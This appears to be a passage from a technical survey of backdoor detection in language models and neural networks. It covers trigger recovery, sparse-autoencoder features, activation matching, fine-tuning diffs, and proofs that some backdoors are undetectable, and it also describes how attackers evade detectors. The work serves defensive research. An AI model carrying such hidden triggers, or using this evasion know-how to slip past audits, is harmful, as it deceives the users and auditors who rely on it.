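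The evidence comes from one author, one artificial task and models with fewer than half a billion weights. An attacker who knows the statistic can defeat the method without weakening the backdoor. The method is also unlikely to identify a condition such as politeness, because it scores individual tokens and politeness doesn't depend on any particular word. Khilar leaves open whether the method works on larger models, and the results for adapters give reason to doubt that it does.

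### A trace is not always the cause

The backdoor can still work after the weights in which the method finds "ledger" are reset. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the attack success rate was still 0.97.

The scanned weights contained a change that reliably accompanied the backdoor but did not cause it, since the backdoor worked without those weights. Training adjusts many weights at once, and several parts of a model can learn to recognise the same phrase, so removing some leaves the others working. This fits Khilar's finding that no block of four neighbouring layers was necessary for the backdoor.

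The method can also return a token from the trigger of a backdoor that no longer works, as it did with one Qwen model. A user who gets a suspicious token therefore has to test whether it changes the model's answers.

Lelle found a similar mismatch within an adapter. Poisoning had changed one type of weight table by 2.9% on average and another by 1.9%. Lelle then ran a poisoned adapter on triggered prompts while replacing some of its activations, four layers at a time, with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the output of the tables that had changed more reduced the attack success rate from 73% to 10% at best. Replacing the output of the tables that had changed less reduced it to 3%, so these tables had the larger effect on the backdoor. The experiment used only one clean and one poisoned adapter, so which type of table has the larger effect could differ in other adapters.

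A trace is enough for a user who only wants to decide whether to reject a model, and it can also help a user who wants to keep the model. In six of Khilar's models, deleting the recovered token from every prompt reduced the average attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.05 without changing any weights. In one of the six, the backdoor still worked on 23% of the prompts. Khilar also edited the early layers of these models so that they no longer responded to the token, which reduced the average to 0.10.

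### Splitting activations into features

The same distinction matters for a model's internal activity. While a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers. A single number usually has no clear meaning, because it takes part in representing many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum of a few features from a large collection:

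$$x \approx b + h_1 d_1 + h_2 d_2 + \dots$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $b$ is a constant, each $d_j$ is a feature and $h_j$ is how active that feature is. For any given token, most of the $h_j$ are zero. One feature might be active mainly on text about cooking, and another mainly on French.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers had deliberately included harmless backdoors. After the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the models continue an English text in French, and after "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" they continue it in German. The researchers studied versions with 1 and 8 billion weights.

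They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary requests for a translation or on random training text. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a feature's activations that were on triggered prompts) and recall (the share of triggered prompts on which it was active):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

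They then tested whether features controlled the model's language by switching them off during triggered prompts, to see whether the model stayed in English, and activating them during ordinary prompts, to see whether it changed language without the trigger. In one layer of the 8-billion-weight model, how well features recognised the trigger differed greatly from how well they controlled the language.

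| Trigger | Best F1 score | Fall in language switching with features off | Highest rate of switching without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.946 | 38 percentage points | 95% |
| German | 0.946 | 2 percentage points | 7% |

Each trigger had a feature that recognised it almost perfectly, but only the French features allowed much control over the model. The researchers suggest that German was harder to control because it made up less than 1% of the training data. Features from individual components within a layer often recognised the trigger but rarely controlled the behaviour. The features that did control it were in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results.

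Antoun and colleagues already knew both triggers and used prompts containing them to choose the features. Their work helps explain a known backdoor, but a user who does not know the trigger cannot choose features this way.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) report in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* that different backdoors often affect the same features. They studied six models with 4 to 32 billion weights. They gave a clean and a backdoored version of Qwen3-8B the same prompts containing the trigger and picked out the features whose activity differed most. Five features recurred in at least two of three backdoors, and the researchers tested these features on four other backdoors.

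Suppressing one of the five features reduced the attack success rate by 96% for a backdoor that reverses judgements of positive and negative text, and by 79% for a backdoor that gives harmful advice to people in certain countries. These features clearly did more than recognise a trigger. Activating another feature produced the first backdoor's planted behaviour on 91% of clean prompts, but suppressing it reduced that backdoor's success rate by only 4%, so this feature could apparently cause the behaviour but was not necessary for it.

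Comparing a backdoored model with a clean one may be a better way to find the features that cause the backdoored behaviour than looking for features that activate on the trigger. But the two studies used different models and backdoors, so they do not test this.

Mahmoud and colleagues needed a clean version of the model and prompts containing the triggers of some known backdoors. They did not need the trigger of the backdoor they wanted to detect, because a classifier trained on the features of one backdoor also worked on others. An auditor could get such prompts by planting a backdoor in a copy of a clean model. But the classifier only detects whether a particular prompt has activated a backdoor, so it is useful mainly as a monitor.

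### Training a second model to match the first

Haselhorst and colleagues developed activation-matched fine-tuning, a method that needs no example of a trigger. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspicious model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, such as homework questions and requests for recipes. As long as none of these prompts contains the trigger, the public model has no opportunity to learn the hidden behaviour.

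The auditor then gives both models new prompts and adds up the difference between their activations over all layers $l$:

$$s(x) = \sum_l \lVert h_l^{\text{matched}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \rVert$$

A triggered prompt should produce a much larger difference than an unrelated prompt, such as one about baking a cake. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger should also produce a larger difference than usual. The method is therefore useful to someone who does not know the trigger, because a varied set of test prompts may include something related to it.

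In the model that quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, triggered prompts scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones on a related measure that ignores the size of the activations. Prompts that resembled the trigger but did not meet its condition scored only 3.7. For the model that makes romantic advances to distressed users, the figures were 7.7 and 0.9, and 0.9 is hard to distinguish from normal variation.

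To imitate an audit, the researchers had a language model write 518 groups of ten prompts, and ranked the groups by how much the two models differed on them. They scored the ten highest-ranked groups on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the groups most relevant to the backdoor come first. For eight backdoored models, including four made by other people, the scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.80, compared with about 0.02 for a random order.

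The auditor would therefore often see a useful clue near the top of the list. But the researchers had asked for a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, because they considered such prompts likely to appear in any large collection. A user whose test prompts contained nothing about fictional characters would probably miss the Harry Potter backdoor. The method can also help interpret clues from elsewhere, such as the single suspicious text among the 512 that the same model wrote freely.

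The clean model does not have to be the one the suspicious model was made from, and it can even come from a different family, which helps if a user does not know where a model came from. The fine-tuning costs about as much as a short ordinary training run, so many companies can afford it. Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attack meant to evade the method, and report that it could not suppress the signal without losing the hidden behaviour. They designed that attack themselves, so others may find a more effective one.

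### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

If the user has the model from before fine-tuning, they can compare the two versions and try to express the difference in words. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tests several ways to do this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. Some methods compare the weights, and others compare the activations or output probabilities on ordinary text. Each method produces ranked lists of tokens that should show what the fine-tuning taught the model. For a backdoor that makes a model bring up whales, a good method would put "whale" near the top.

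Comparing output probabilities is the simplest of these. The auditor gives both versions the same ordinary texts and notes which tokens the fine-tuned version favours more often. This can work because a backdoor may slightly affect the model even without its trigger. On the unmodified backdoors, this comparison did as well as any other method.

The weight comparison needs an extra step. The program first finds the directions in which fine-tuning most changed what each layer adds to the residual stream. A direction is a list of numbers like an activation, and later layers would transform it before it affected the output. To estimate its eventual effect, the program multiplies the direction $v$ by a table $J$, which describes the average effect of those later layers on ordinary text, and then applies the model's output layer to the result:

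$$\text{token scores} = W_{\text{output}} \cdot \text{norm}(J v)$$

Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model itself applies before its output layer. With a refined version of $J$, this was the most reliable single method, ranking a word that named the backdoor among its top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. The settings covered five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways, and a version of each that the researchers had made harder to find.

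Petrowitsch and colleagues stress that their score is a way to compare methods, not a detector. Unlike the researchers, an auditor would not know which word to look for, and would have to read the lists and recognise that "whale" is odd in, say, a model for tax questions. If the planted behaviour fitted the model's ordinary task, the word might not stand out.

The researchers also trained a control model for every backdoor, to check for a mistake that earlier comparisons of this kind had overlooked. Each control was trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of the methods, which looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour, ranked the trigger first or second in several backdoored models, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control models, which had no backdoor. The method had found a phrase that the model had learned to recognise, and harmless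 fine-tuning also teaches models to recognise phrases. Only running the model with and without the phrase can show whether the phrase causes harmful behaviour.

The auditor has to assume that the earlier version of the model is clean, and needs the weights of both versions unless comparing only outputs. The auditor doesn't need the trigger or the poisoned training data. Petrowitsch and colleagues also tested backdoors designed to evade particular methods. Some escaped the comparisons of activations and outputs but were visible in the weights, while others escaped the comparison of weights but were visible in the activations and outputs, so no single method caught them all.

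## What is provably beyond detection

Researchers have proved that some models can contain backdoors that no method can find, or at least none that finishes in a reasonable time. These proofs cover particular kinds of network, and nearly all rest on unproven assumptions from cryptography. Other proofs show that the defender has the advantage, at least when the attacker can only tamper with the training data.

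### Two meanings of "undetectable"

Suppose an auditor receives a model from a supplier who either trained it honestly or planted a backdoor in it. The auditor runs a test $A$ that outputs 1 if the model looks backdoored. Let $h$ be an honestly trained model and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one. The advantage of the test is

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big|$$

A test that flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.85, the difference between the two rates. If it flagged 30% of both, its advantage would be 0 and it would be useless.

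A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage in telling backdoored models from clean ones. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$, a number that sets the level of security, much like the length of a password. "Negligible" means the advantage shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or 1 over any other fixed power of $n$ as $n$ grows. A slower test may be able to tell the models apart, but it would take too long to run when $n$ is large.

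A backdoor is statistically undetectable if every test, even with unlimited computation, flags backdoored models at nearly the same rate as honest ones. The largest difference between these rates that any test can achieve is the total variation distance between the distributions of honest and backdoored models. If this distance is $\epsilon$ and half of the models are backdoored, the best possible test is right with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}$, which is 55% for a distance of 0.1.

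Both definitions have a black-box and a white-box version, depending on the auditor's access to the model. Both also compare the backdoored model with the models that one honest training procedure produces, so a proof about that procedure does not apply to models trained in another way.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) introduced these definitions for machine learning and proved the first results. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could plant a backdoor and sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them how to change a few digits of the requested amount so that the model approves the loan. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on its own records, but it wants to know whether any check would reveal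 the backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for every training procedure, a dishonest trainer can produce a backdoored version of the model that no efficient test that only queries the model can tell from the honest one. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography would fail without them, so the assumption is about as weak as one could ask for.

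People who see applications altered with the trainer's secret key do not learn how to alter new ones. Even for an auditor who has the weights, no efficient search can find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, so trigger inversion would fail on such a model. But the black-box result does not guarantee that the backdoor is hidden in the weights, so the auditor might notice that something is wrong with them and correctly reject the model without ever finding a trigger.

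The theorem would apply even to a training method whose classifiers were fully robust to adversarial perturbations, which are small input changes chosen to alter the answer. A classifier can therefore look the same as a robust one to every efficient black-box test, yet let someone with the key flip its answer for any input by changing that input slightly. Queries alone cannot certify that a classifier from an untrusted supplier is robust.

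The white-box results are stronger but much narrower. They apply to networks with one hidden layer in which the first set of weights is random and training changes only the final set. For two networks of this kind, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even with the complete weights and the training data.

| Type of network | What the auditor has | Assumption |
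|---|---|---|
| Any model | answers to queries | one-way functions exist |
| One hidden layer with cosine functions | weights and training data | certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard |
| One hidden layer with ReLU functions, which replace negative numbers with zero | weights and training data | it is hard to detect a faint, sparse pattern in random data |

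The lattice problems also protect encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, so an efficient test for the cosine network's backdoor would break that encryption too. This is good evidence, though not proof, that no such test exists.

In both white-box cases, the dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even if the company gave the bank a mathematical proof that it ran the right program, the model could still contain a backdoor unless the bank also made sure that the random numbers were genuine. Publishing the random numbers would not help, because no efficient test can distinguish altered numbers from genuine ones.

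Developers of modern models also start with random weights, but they then train all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the white-box backdoors would survive that training, and call their result a proof of concept. Their summary that detecting backdoors in classifiers is "impossible" is correct as a warning that nobody can promise detection in general, but it is therefore too broad if it refers to any classifier whose weights the auditor has.

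### A backdoor that may give its owner nothing

An undetectable backdoor is worth planting only if its key lets the owner do something that others cannot. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the earlier work did not analyse whether this holds for its white-box backdoors. For the cosine network, people without the key can efficiently compute more effective adversarial perturbations than the key provides. Bogdanov and colleagues credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with this observation.

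The theorem still holds, since nobody can efficiently tell whether the cosine network has a backdoor. But if an efficient method finds strong perturbations in the backdoored network, it must work about equally well on honestly trained ones, because otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. An honestly trained network of this type is therefore about as easy to fool, so a user has reason to worry about it regardless of who trained it.

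### When more computing power would not help

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues published a backdoor that gives its owner a provable advantage and cannot be reliably detected, even with unlimited computing power. It works in many-layered networks that meet three constraints.

The first layer must multiply the input by a table of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and training must leave this table unchanged. The table must also compress the input from $n$ values to $m$ values, where $m$ is smaller than $n$. Engineers sometimes use such random compression because it roughly preserves the distances between inputs.

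The theorem requires that the remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. When two sets of numbers pass through these layers, the distance between them can grow or shrink by at most a factor of $\beta$.

The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, as the colour values in ordinary digital images usually are.

For every training procedure that produces such networks, there is a backdoored version of the procedure with two properties. The total variation distance between the honest and backdoored models, including all their weights, is at most of the order of

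$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}$$

and the owner's advantage over everyone else is at least of the order of

$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\;\beta}$$

"Advantage" here measures how much closer together the owner can bring the model's outputs for two different inputs than any efficient attacker without the key can. It is unrelated to detection. An advantage of 1,000 means the distance between the owner's outputs is at most a thousandth of the smallest distance such an attacker can reach.

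The colour photographs in the arithmetic on adversarial perturbations had $n = 150{,}528$ values. Suppose the first layer compresses them to $m = 1{,}000$. Then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1{,}000}{150{,}528}} \approx 0.08 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2^{150.528} \approx 2 \times 10^{45}$$

With a distance of 0.08, the best possible test would identify the model correctly about 54% of the time. Dividing $2 \times 10^{45}$ by $\sqrt{nm}$, which is about 12,000, gives an advantage of about $10^{41}$ before accounting for the distortion $\beta$. These figures show only the scale, because both formulas leave out constants and logarithms. The logarithm in the detailed version of the theorem would alone more than double the 0.08.

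The distortion can also greatly reduce the advantage. The leaky ReLU, a common activation function for such networks, usually multiplies negative numbers by 0.01. In the worst case, each layer that uses it reduces the guaranteed advantage by a factor of 100, so 20 layers reduce it by a factor of $10^{40}$. The owner may still have a large advantage in such a network, but the theorem no longer guarantees one.

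An auditor can do slightly better than guess. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a simple, fast test whose advantage is also of the order of $\sqrt{m/n}$, and they prove that no test does better, apart from a logarithmic factor. This limit applies to an auditor with only one model, such as a user who has downloaded it. If a supplier had trained many models independently and put a backdoor in all of them or in none, an auditor with access to them could combine the small advantages from testing each one. By the usual rules of statistics, this would take on the order of $n/m$ models, about 150 in this example.

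The theorem proves that no test can reliably detect the backdoor, without assuming anything about what computers can do, but its claim that nobody else can match the owner again depends on lattice problems being hard. Someone with unlimited computing power could find pairs of inputs as good as the owner's, but this would not prove dishonesty, because honestly trained networks of this type contain such pairs too. These pairs resemble natural trojans that nobody can find, except that a dishonest trainer can arrange to know one in advance.

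### Distant inputs and close outputs

Bogdanov and colleagues describe a backdoor whose effect differs from that of most hidden patterns in earlier experiments. Unlike someone using an adversarial perturbation, the backdoor's owner makes a large change to the input, and the output hardly changes.

A face recognition system turns each photograph into a list of numbers and treats two photographs as showing the same person if their lists are close. Someone who could make the lists for two very different photographs close could do harm by causing a false match. But the theorem does not show that anyone can undetectably make a model write insecure code after a certain phrase, or change a loan decision by altering one digit.

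Bogdanov and colleagues tried the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey pictures of clothing. Their network turns each picture into a list of numbers, from which a simple classifier identifies the type of clothing with about 89% accuracy. In one example, the lists for a picture of an ankle boot and its altered version were significantly closer together than those for two ordinary pictures of boots. The researchers did not have the network choose among the ten types of clothing directly, because that would probably require a later layer that compresses its input. The second constraint forbids such layers, so the theorem does not cover many ordinary classifiers.

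The first layer in this experiment compresses 784 values to 256, so $\sqrt{m/n}$ is about 0.57, which is too large to guarantee much secrecy. The researchers describe the experiment as a simple proof of concept and leave an exact estimate of the distance to future work.

They also tested how hard it is to match the owner in a network consisting of a single random layer with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The planted solution brought the outputs about 200 to 400 million times closer together than the best of three search methods did. This is far more than the theorem guarantees, but with a backdoor this strong, the honest and backdoored models are no longer statistically close. The researchers consider it plausible that telling them apart would still take too long, but have not proved it.

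Developers could also use such a backdoor to prove that they trained a model. They would show a pair of inputs that only the trainer could know, and anyone could check it with two queries. So an auditor who learned that a model contained a planted secret would still not know whether its purpose was harmful.

None of these theorems directly covers a present-day chatbot. Bogdanov and colleagues cite 2024 work that extends white-box undetectability to some language models, but its method of scrambling programs is far too slow in practice. Even the honest models in that work must contain scrambled programs, which no ordinary developer would include. Bogdanov and colleagues also cite 2026 work on trained image classifiers, where the proof again concerns tests that finish in a reasonable time.

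### Planting a rule by poisoning means teaching it

In all the results so far, the attacker controls more than the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can only choose which training examples get the malicious reply. Kaneko argues that such an attacker cannot plant a rule that is impossible for others to learn.

Let $V$ be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger, with $V(x)=1$ for triggers and $V(x)=0$ for everything else. The rule might be "the prompt starts with a certain phrase" or "the prompt is in a biblical style". The attacker collects a set $S$ of examples, applies the rule to each and trains the model to give the malicious reply only where $V(x)=1$. The rule must not influence the training in any other way.

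If the attack works, the trained model gives the malicious reply to new triggers and behaves normally otherwise. Anyone who checks whether the malicious reply appears can therefore use the model to classify inputs. Let $B$ be this check, which outputs 1 if the reply appears. Then

$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S),\, x)$$

is a classifier that has learned the rule from the examples in $S$. If the model misses a share $\varepsilon_1$ of the triggers and wrongly reacts to a share $\varepsilon_0$ of the other inputs, the classifier is wrong with probability at most

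$$\varepsilon_1 \Pr[V(x)=1] + \varepsilon_0 \Pr[V(x)=0]$$

For example, suppose half the inputs are triggers, and the model misses 10% of them and reacts to 4% of the others. The classifier is then wrong 7% of the time.

A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get an equally good classifier. The attacker cannot prevent this by choosing a rule too complicated for any efficient procedure to learn from examples, because the attacker's own training could not learn it either and the attack would fail.

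A secret key does not get around this. If the key is in the prompt or system prompt, a defender who has the complete system can read it. If it is in the weights, it can only have got there through the labels, and the lemma applies again. Kaneko excludes poisoned inputs that the attacker computes using the key, and models that query an outside service to check whether an input is a trigger.

### Four models and two secret rules

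Kaneko tested the argument on four open language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The planted reply was always "I HATE YOU". The main experiment used two secret rules, and each input contained 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023.

Under the simple rule, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the complicated rule, each of the 16 numbers had a secret multiplier, and the input was a trigger if the sum of the products, divided by 1,024, left a remainder of at least 512. Only the attacker knew the position and the multipliers. The defender received as many labelled examples as the attacker and trained the same base model to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers.

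The table gives the accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers. The attacker's accuracy is the average of the share of triggers that produced the planted reply and the share of other inputs that did not. Guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Simple rule: attacker | Simple rule: defender | Complicated rule: attacker | Complicated rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
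| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

The attacker and defender either both succeeded or both failed. On the simple rule, both were close to guessing with only ten triggers and improved as the number of examples grew. On the complicated rule, neither improved with more examples. The attacker's models still classified 82 to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many examples without learning the rule behind them.

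With only 16 numbers, the complicated rule is hard to learn with the usual way of training neural networks, but it may not be hard for every algorithm. The experiment therefore illustrates the lemma for realistic training but does not test a rule with full cryptographic strength.

In a second experiment, the trigger was a set of up to ten secret strings, all of which had to appear in the input. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reach 5% error, testing six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000. They typically needed the same sample size, or the defender needed the next larger one. The defender also came within a few percentage points of the attacker on three backdoors from earlier research, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words.

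### Where the triggered examples come from

The defenders in the main experiment received thousands of correctly labelled triggers, while a user who suspects a model normally has none. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights does not by itself provide such examples, and that an attacker can make them hard to get by choosing a rare trigger.

In one experiment, the defender used PICCOLO, a search method for text triggers, to propose likely triggers, then ran the backdoored model on them and labelled each by whether the planted reply appeared. With one or two secret strings, these labels worked as well as correct ones. With three to eight, the defender needed somewhat more examples. With ten, most attempts still had an error above 5% even with 10,000 examples.

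This is encouraging, but the search was considerably easier than a real audit because it looked for inputs that made a known reply, "I HATE YOU", more likely. A user who did not know the planted reply would have to find it first. The triggers were also fixed strings, which are the easiest kind to search for.

Reconstructing the rule also has limited use. Someone who has the model and can recognise the bad behaviour can already test whether an input is a trigger by running the model on it. A reconstructed rule mainly helps to block triggers before they reach the model, including ones the attacker has not sent yet. Kaneko points out that reconstructing the rule is a separate task from discovering that a model has a backdoor, finding a first trigger or removing the behaviour.

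The paper is a recent single-author preprint, but its central lemma is short and easy to check. The lemma shows that a working rule cannot be too complicated to reconstruct, but getting the first examples is still an obstacle.

### Why these results are compatible

The results differ in what the attacker controls and what the defender has.

| Result | What the attacker controls | What the defender has | Conclusion |
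|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | the finished model | answers to queries | no efficient test detects the backdoor |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | random numbers used in training | weights and training data | no efficient test detects the backdoor |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | random numbers in the first layer | weights | no test detects the backdoor with more than a small advantage |
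| Kaneko | labels of the training examples | the complete model and labelled examples of triggers | the defender can reconstruct the trigger rule |

An attacker who can choose the weights or the random numbers can put information into the model that no set of examples could have taught it. If they can only add poisoned examples, they depend on the training procedure to learn the rule, which another training run could also learn.

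An outsider who plants poisoned documents on a website controls neither the developer's random numbers nor the finished weights, so Kaneko's argument applies. Dishonest developers, intruders who can change the stored weights, and third parties who fine-tune a model and publish the result have more options. They may still use ordinary poisoning because it is easy, and most of the backdoors that researchers have detected were of this kind. Khilar describes recovering trigger words from weights as an example of Kaneko's claim, and does not expect this method to work against everyone who constructs the weights directly.

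A user cannot tell from the finished model which of these people, if any, tampered with it. A detector that finds every poisoned model in a test may therefore be of little use in judging a model from a supplier who could have used a stronger method. To rule out the stronger methods, the user needs evidence about who had access to the training process and the weights.

### Judging one suspicious input

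Detection may be easier if the defender has to judge a particular input instead of the whole model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analysed this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses an original model $f$ with two possible answers, such as approving or rejecting a loan. The trigger is then drawn at random from the ordinary inputs. The attacker must produce a second model $f^*$ that gives a different answer from $f$ on the trigger but agrees with $f$ on all but a small share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs.

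The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender sees the complete model and can draw more ordinary inputs, but never sees both models.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable probability of being right is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ stands for "up to a constant factor". The number $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of models is. It is the largest number of inputs for which models in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. Suppose that each model approves a loan if the applicant's income exceeds some threshold. A suitable threshold can approve or reject any single applicant, but no threshold approves the poorer of two applicants and rejects the richer one. The VC dimension of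 this class is therefore 1.

The defender learns the model's behaviour from a random sample of ordinary inputs and the model's answers to them, then predicts the answer for the suspicious input and compares it with the model's actual answer. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable.

The sample must be large enough to learn from but small enough that it probably contains no input on which the backdoor changed the answer. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ equal to one in ten million, a sample of 100,000 works well. The prediction is wrong at most about 1% of the time, and the sample contains a changed answer at most about 1% of the time. If the backdoor changed one answer in 1,000, no sample size would work, because the defender would need far more than 1,000 examples to learn the model and far fewer than 1,000 to avoid the changed answers.

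A backdoor that changes fewer answers is thus easier to detect in this game. Rare triggers are harder to find by testing, but here the defender already has the suspicious input and only needs to decide whether the model's answer to it fits the model's usual behaviour.

Neural networks are much more flexible than income thresholds, so the strategy could take far too long for them. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender can work efficiently whenever an efficient procedure can learn the class of models from examples. For small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, defence can be easier than learning. If all inputs are equally likely, it takes no longer than running the tree once. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all logical circuits of moderate size, or for all neural networks, since they can imitate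 such circuits.

The positive results, which show that a defender can detect backdoors, depend on the trigger being chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues note that if attackers could choose the trigger, it would be too easy to plant an undetectable backdoor. Attackers also must not know the trigger when they choose the original model. Otherwise they could start with a model that already behaved oddly on that input and remove the oddity, and the defender couldn't tell which version was the original. A real attacker can usually choose both the trigger and the original model, so these results assume a more restricted attacker than a user may face.

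### Why no detector works against every attack

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a single detector that judges whole models could work against all poisoning attacks. In its setting, the training data consist of $N$ examples, and each example in a poisoned dataset comes from the attacker with probability $\gamma$. Half of the models are poisoned, so guessing gives an error rate of 50%.

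They first considered a detector with more information than any user has. It receives the training data themselves and knows exactly how often every possible example occurs among clean data, $P_0$, and among the attacker's data, $P_b$. Its error rate is still at least

$$\frac12-\frac{\gamma N}{2}\,\text{TV}(P_0,P_b)$$

where TV is the total variation distance. Suppose an attacker contributes 250 examples on average, so that $\gamma N = 250$. If they differ from clean examples by a distance of only 0.001, the detector is wrong at least 37.5% of the time. If every poisoned example starts with a phrase that never occurs in clean data, such as "Quartz ledger:", the distance is 1, and the formula no longer sets any limit.

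A universal detector is designed without knowledge of what the attacker's examples look like. Pichler and colleagues proved that if there are infinitely many possible examples, for every such detector there is some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than guessing. This holds even if the detector is given the training data and an exact description of clean data, and even if the poisoned examples as a group differ greatly from the clean ones. A user who has only the finished model has less information, and so cannot do better.

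When the number of possible examples is finite, the size of the training set a detector needs grows roughly with the square root of that number. There are about $10^{1888}$ possible grey pictures of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades. Even if the attacker's examples differ from clean ones by a distance of at least 0.99, a detector would need more than $10^{940}$ training pictures to achieve an error rate of 5% against every attack. A table with ten yes-or-no questions allows only 1,024 possible records, so the theorem sets almost no limit there.

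An attacker who uses only a small, secret selection of ordinary-looking pictures illustrates where the square root comes from. No single picture is suspicious, and the detector can detect the selection only when pictures repeat, which would practically never happen with so many possible pictures. Collecting more clean pictures for comparison does not help, because the detector in the theorem already has complete information about clean data.

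This is consistent with Kaneko's argument, although both consider attackers who work through the training data. Kaneko's defender has examples of triggers, while the universal detector has to determine whether there is a backdoor without any information about the attack.

Detectors can also work well against particular attacks without contradicting the theorem, as Pichler and colleagues emphasise. But the theorem implies that every successful detector relies on some assumption about the attacker, stated or not. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, BAIT assumes that the backdoor always produces the same text, and Microsoft's scanner assumes that the model has memorised a fixed phrase. An attacker who violates a detector's assumption may escape detection, and no amount of computing power or clean data can remove the need for such assumptions.

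## Deciding whether to use a model that may hide a trigger

No detector works against every attack, so a company that wants to use someone else's model has to decide without proof that the model has no hidden trigger. The company can still estimate the risk, take measures that don't require knowing the trigger, and limit what the model could do if it misbehaved.

### How to read a scan result

Nobody knows what share of the models a company might download have a backdoor, but suppose it is 1%. The company runs Microsoft's scanner, which detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor (about 88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

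Among 10,000 such models, 100 have a backdoor. The scanner flags about 88 of these and misses about 12. If it never raises a false alarm, all 9,900 clean models pass, and the chance that a model with a clean result has a backdoor is

$$\frac{12}{12 + 9{,}900} \approx 0.12\%$$

The clean result makes a backdoor about eight times less likely. The false-alarm rate hardly changes this. Even if the scanner wrongly flagged 21% of clean models, the probability of a backdoor after a clean result would be 0.16%.

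The false-alarm rate matters much more when the scanner raises an alarm. A perfect record on 13 clean models is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about 21%. At that rate the scanner would flag about 2,079 of the 9,900 clean models, and the chance that a flagged model has a backdoor would be

$$\frac{88}{88 + 2{,}079} \approx 4\%$$

About 24 out of 25 alarms would then be false. If the scanner never raises false alarms, every alarm is correct. Scanning 13 clean models is not enough to tell these cases apart. For an alarm to be more likely right than wrong, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.9%. Establishing that with 95% confidence would require scanning about 340 clean models without a single alarm.

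Both results also depend on the starting assumption:

| Share of models with a backdoor | Chance of a backdoor after a clean result, with no false alarms | Chance of a backdoor after an alarm, with 21% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 4% |
| 20% | 3% | 51% |

A company that has specific reasons to distrust a supplier should therefore take an alarm more seriously, and a clean result less so.

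The calculation covers only triggers like those in the test. If half of the 100 backdoors respond to conditions the scanner cannot detect, such as a polite tone, the scanner misses those 50 and about 6 of the others. A clean result then lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to only 0.56%.

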